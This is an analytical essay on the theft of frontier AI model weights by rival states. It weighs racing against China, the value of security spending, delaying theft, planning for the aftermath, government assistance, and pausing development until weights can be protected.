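| Nobody should build very capable models until they can protect them | Current weakness | The expected harm from theft outweighs the benefit of having the model sooner |

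### Racing a rival who may take the result

Habryka's forecast that China would just steal the weights was a reply to people who thought it important to beat China, a goal he did not share. They answered that Anthropic had committed to withstanding such attacks, and that if this was possible, OpenAI would be unlikely to let its own weights be stolen. They and Habryka argued only about whether the laboratories could prevent theft, and neither side questioned that theft would defeat the purpose of racing.

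But Habryka's inference requires China, and not just any state, to steal the leading model before the developer's lead runs out. If an American developer is a year ahead and China steals its model after that year has passed, China gets something it could already have built, and the developer has had its whole lead. Racing would gain nothing only if China stole the model almost immediately and had enough chips to use it as well as its developer does. A later or less certain theft would only reduce the gain. Racing might still be a bad idea because it has drawbacks of its own, but anyone arguing that would have to weigh them against the remaining gain.

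Recent estimates put the American lead at less than a year. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased it. Gekker and colleagues warn that stolen weights could wipe out "potentially years of technological advantage", but stealing them cannot advance China by years if China is only months behind.

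A smaller lead also gives the country that is behind less reason to steal. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the security supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about a very fast AI race. In the scenario, China is about six months behind until it steals the best American model in early 2027. One of the scenario's writers later explained that China doesn't steal again because another copy is not worth the effort. It is only two or three months behind after the first theft, and the Americans have made a second much harder. On this reasoning, theft narrows a lead but doesn't eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a similarly limited Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing technology to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five.

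Some objections to racing apply even if the weights are safe from theft. Lawfare argues that military technology has always spread quickly between rivals, so a temporary lead is of little use unless the leader uses it to disable the other side permanently. The essayist Gwern asks what the winner of a race to human-level AI is supposed to do next, if it stands by while others catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that less ambitious operations than weight theft could also erase much of a country's lead.

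### What security money buys

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. He finds this view reasonable because defending against such attackers is extremely hard, but he thinks that protection is sometimes worth the effort and that weights are a good thing to protect.

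To show that security money is wasted, a doomer needs the strong version of the claim, that a top-tier state will nearly always succeed whatever the defence. (A company deciding on its own budget needs this to hold only for defences it could afford.) The ordinary impossibility version is only that the state's chance of success stays above some acceptable threshold. If that threshold were 20 percent, spending that cut the chance from 95 to 50 percent would miss it but still prevent almost half of the thefts. The doomer must also believe that there is no value in keeping out criminals and weaker states, or in making theft more expensive or delaying it.

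The cost of theft matters because attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who invests only as much as the expected gains justify. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first spends more too, then cuts back, and finally gives up when the defender's spending reaches a level called the "Price of Deterrence". In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. An attack that is technically possible may not be worth pursuing if the defender will probably find the flaw first or repair it soon after the break-in.

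These models don't show how much a state would spend to get frontier weights. If it valued them highly enough, no realistic defence would deter it, and a moderate defence might only provoke a bigger attack. But a defence can reduce theft without being unbeatable.

Pixel Envy's *A Case Against Security Nihilism* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on NSO, a company that sells phone-hacking tools. Green argued that NSO could have a list of 50,000 target numbers because its exploits were cheap enough, and the risk of losing them low enough, to use at scale. If attacks cost more, the attacker has to choose among targets, and the same applies to attacks on AI laboratories. On RAND's scale, OC4 operations are routine for leading states, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they rank highest. A defence that only an OC5 operation can beat therefore leaves a state with few chances to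 take the weights.

### Theft in month 1 or month 9

Suppose a developer finishes a model that no Chinese company will match for 12 months. If China steals the weights at the end of month 1, the developer loses 11 months of its lead. If better security delays the theft until the end of month 9, the developer loses only three. The security didn't prevent the theft, but it preserved eight more months, or two-thirds of the lead.

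A developer can use eight months to help others repair their software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A thief who had such a model in month 1 could search for flaws that most software makers had not yet fixed, but by month 9 many of those flaws would be gone. Anthropic also argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI. That benefit depends on whether governments use the time. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese rivals behind.

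Delaying a theft is worth less if the thief can take a newer model when he succeeds. An intruder who steals the developer's latest model in month 9, instead of the one from the start of the year, also gets nine months of progress. Banerjee suggests that a state might have only one chance, because the laboratories would tighten their security after a theft. That would give the state a reason to wait for the most valuable model.

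Security may also slow the developer down. Suppose the precautions reduce its lead from 12 months to six but prevent theft during those six. If theft in month 1 was otherwise certain, the developer is still better off, because it keeps its lead for six months instead of one. If the chance of theft in month 1 was only *q*, and weights not stolen then would have stayed safe all year, the developer's expected lead without the precautions was 12 − 11*q* months. The precautions then lengthen the expected lead only if *q* is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. So the more certain someone is of an early theft, the more of the lead they should be willing to give up to delay it, unless they also think that delay is impossible.

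### Planning for the aftermath

In the discussion with Greenblatt, another commenter asked jbash whether it was better to work on reducing the harm after a theft or to press developers for unprecedentedly strict security. jbash had no good answer but leaned towards the first, and called trying to convince developers "fundamentally futile". jbash argued that the security they needed, "if it's possible", would basically shut them down, and a less careful rival would take their place. jbash had often told people in the security industry what a given level of assurance required, but they had said they wouldn't do it and then adopted a poor substitute.

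The words "if it's possible" leave open whether a sufficient defence exists, so this is an argument from infeasibility. It is a good reason to plan for theft, but a weaker claim would also justify planning. If *p* is the chance of theft and a plan would avoid a loss of *B* when theft happens, the plan is worth making whenever *p* × *B* exceeds its cost. For example, a $100 million plan that would avoid $10 billion of harm is worth making at any *p* above 1 percent. Even a laboratory that met Greenblatt's standard, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of theft over two years, should have a plan.

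Giving up prevention is much harder to justify. Suppose a theft would do $25 billion of harm without the plan and $15 billion with it, and that precautions would cut the chance of theft from 60 to 30 percent. The precautions would then prevent an average of $7.5 billion in harm without the plan and $4.5 billion with it. Prevention becomes pointless only if the plan removes nearly all the harm or the precautions barely change the chance or timing of theft.

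A plan is unlikely to remove nearly all the harm, because a developer can't take back a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens stolen weights to openly released ones, except that a stolen model may come without any of the usual mitigations. The thief also doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful. The security writer Schneier summarises a paper on terrorism that proposes comparing every protective measure with doing nothing and spending the money on rebuilding and compensation. That comparison is fair for a bridge, which can be rebuilt, but money can't make stolen weights secret again. According to the paper, protection also makes sense only when it is feasible for a whole class of targets. This supports jbash's position better, since a thief who can't get into one laboratory may find a similar model at another.

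jbash also doubted that developers would plan for theft, because they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail. Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that its protections don't cover the strongest state attacks suggests that a developer can accept at least part of this.

### Bringing in the government

The case for public help depends on the impossibility version being false and the infeasibility version being true. If no defence could work, governments would waste their money too. If companies could build a sufficient defence and stay competitive, they would not need governments to build it for them.

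Many security specialists seem to hold this combination of views. Dean reports that anonymous polls at AI security workshops showed a consensus that companies would probably need government assistance to reach SL5, and some consensus that this would take top-priority assistance and more than six months. Dean forecasts that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to move from the equivalent of SL3 to that of SL5, which he defines as a 95 percent chance of holding off an OC5 operation for two months. Another poll showed a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. A person can consistently hold both views if they expect the help to come too late to prevent the theft. People who attend such workshops may worry more about theft than other specialists do, and may be more inclined to think that security work can succeed.

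A government could also have reason to act even if the infeasibility version were false. War on the Rocks disputes the argument that companies already have strong incentives to behave responsibly. A company that loses its weights bears only part of the harm, so it may spend too little on a defence it could afford. That would justify a legal requirement, but it would not show that companies need public money or intelligence officers to meet it.

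The case for a government takeover also depends on the premise that help and regulation would not be enough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of Ladish's 2024 talk, supports a public-private partnership and warns that government involvement has its own risks.

### Waiting until the model can be protected

The conclusion that developers should not build very capable models until they can protect them needs only the current-weakness version and a judgement about harm. Anthropic's old commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worked roughly this way. Such a rule can make sense even if theft is unlikely, because a 10 percent chance may be too high if the stolen model could help someone kill millions of people. The rule has to cover training as well as release, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist.

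The stronger versions affect how long a developer would have to wait. If the laboratories are merely weak today, the wait lasts until the developer finishes its defences. If the infeasibility version is true, it lasts until a government helps or rivals accept the same burden, and if the impossibility version is true, the wait is permanent.

The judgement about harm also depends on what everyone else does. If less careful rivals carried on, as Karnofsky fears, one company's restraint might prevent little harm. This objection is weaker against a pause that binds every developer. Habryka, quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause. But he called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought that stopping because of that policy would be wrong.

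### "Assume they will steal it" as a rule of thumb

A minister or a company board can't estimate all these probabilities and may reasonably want a simple rule, such as "Assume they will steal it." Wrongly assuming theft could do less harm than wrongly assuming safety. If the first mistake does harm *A* and the second does harm *B*, the rule is better whenever the chance of theft is above *A*/(*A* + *B*). If *B* is nine times *A*, that threshold is 10 percent.

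*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Players who hadn't secured their systems often discovered near the end that their earlier successes might have been for nothing. These players would have done better to expect theft from the start, if that had led them to spend more on security, though the games are not evidence of how often real states steal.

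The rule works well for decisions that don't affect the chance of theft, such as whether to write a response plan or rely on a long lead. It also works for deciding whether to train a model that would be catastrophic if stolen, because if the developer decides against it, there are no weights to steal.

Assuming that theft will happen works badly for decisions about the defence itself. A board that cuts its security budget because it expects a theft makes the theft more likely, and may later take the theft as proof that it was right. Bishop Fox, a security firm, warns that people who believe everything can be hacked may leave a critical flaw unfixed because they expect another one next month. The firm has an interest in selling security, but its warning applies especially to defences that take years to build. A developer that gives up on secure chips in 2026 will not have them in 2029, even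 if they would have worked. "Assume states will try, and that they will get whatever you leave unprotected" is just as easy to remember and doesn't give the board a reason to cut the budget.
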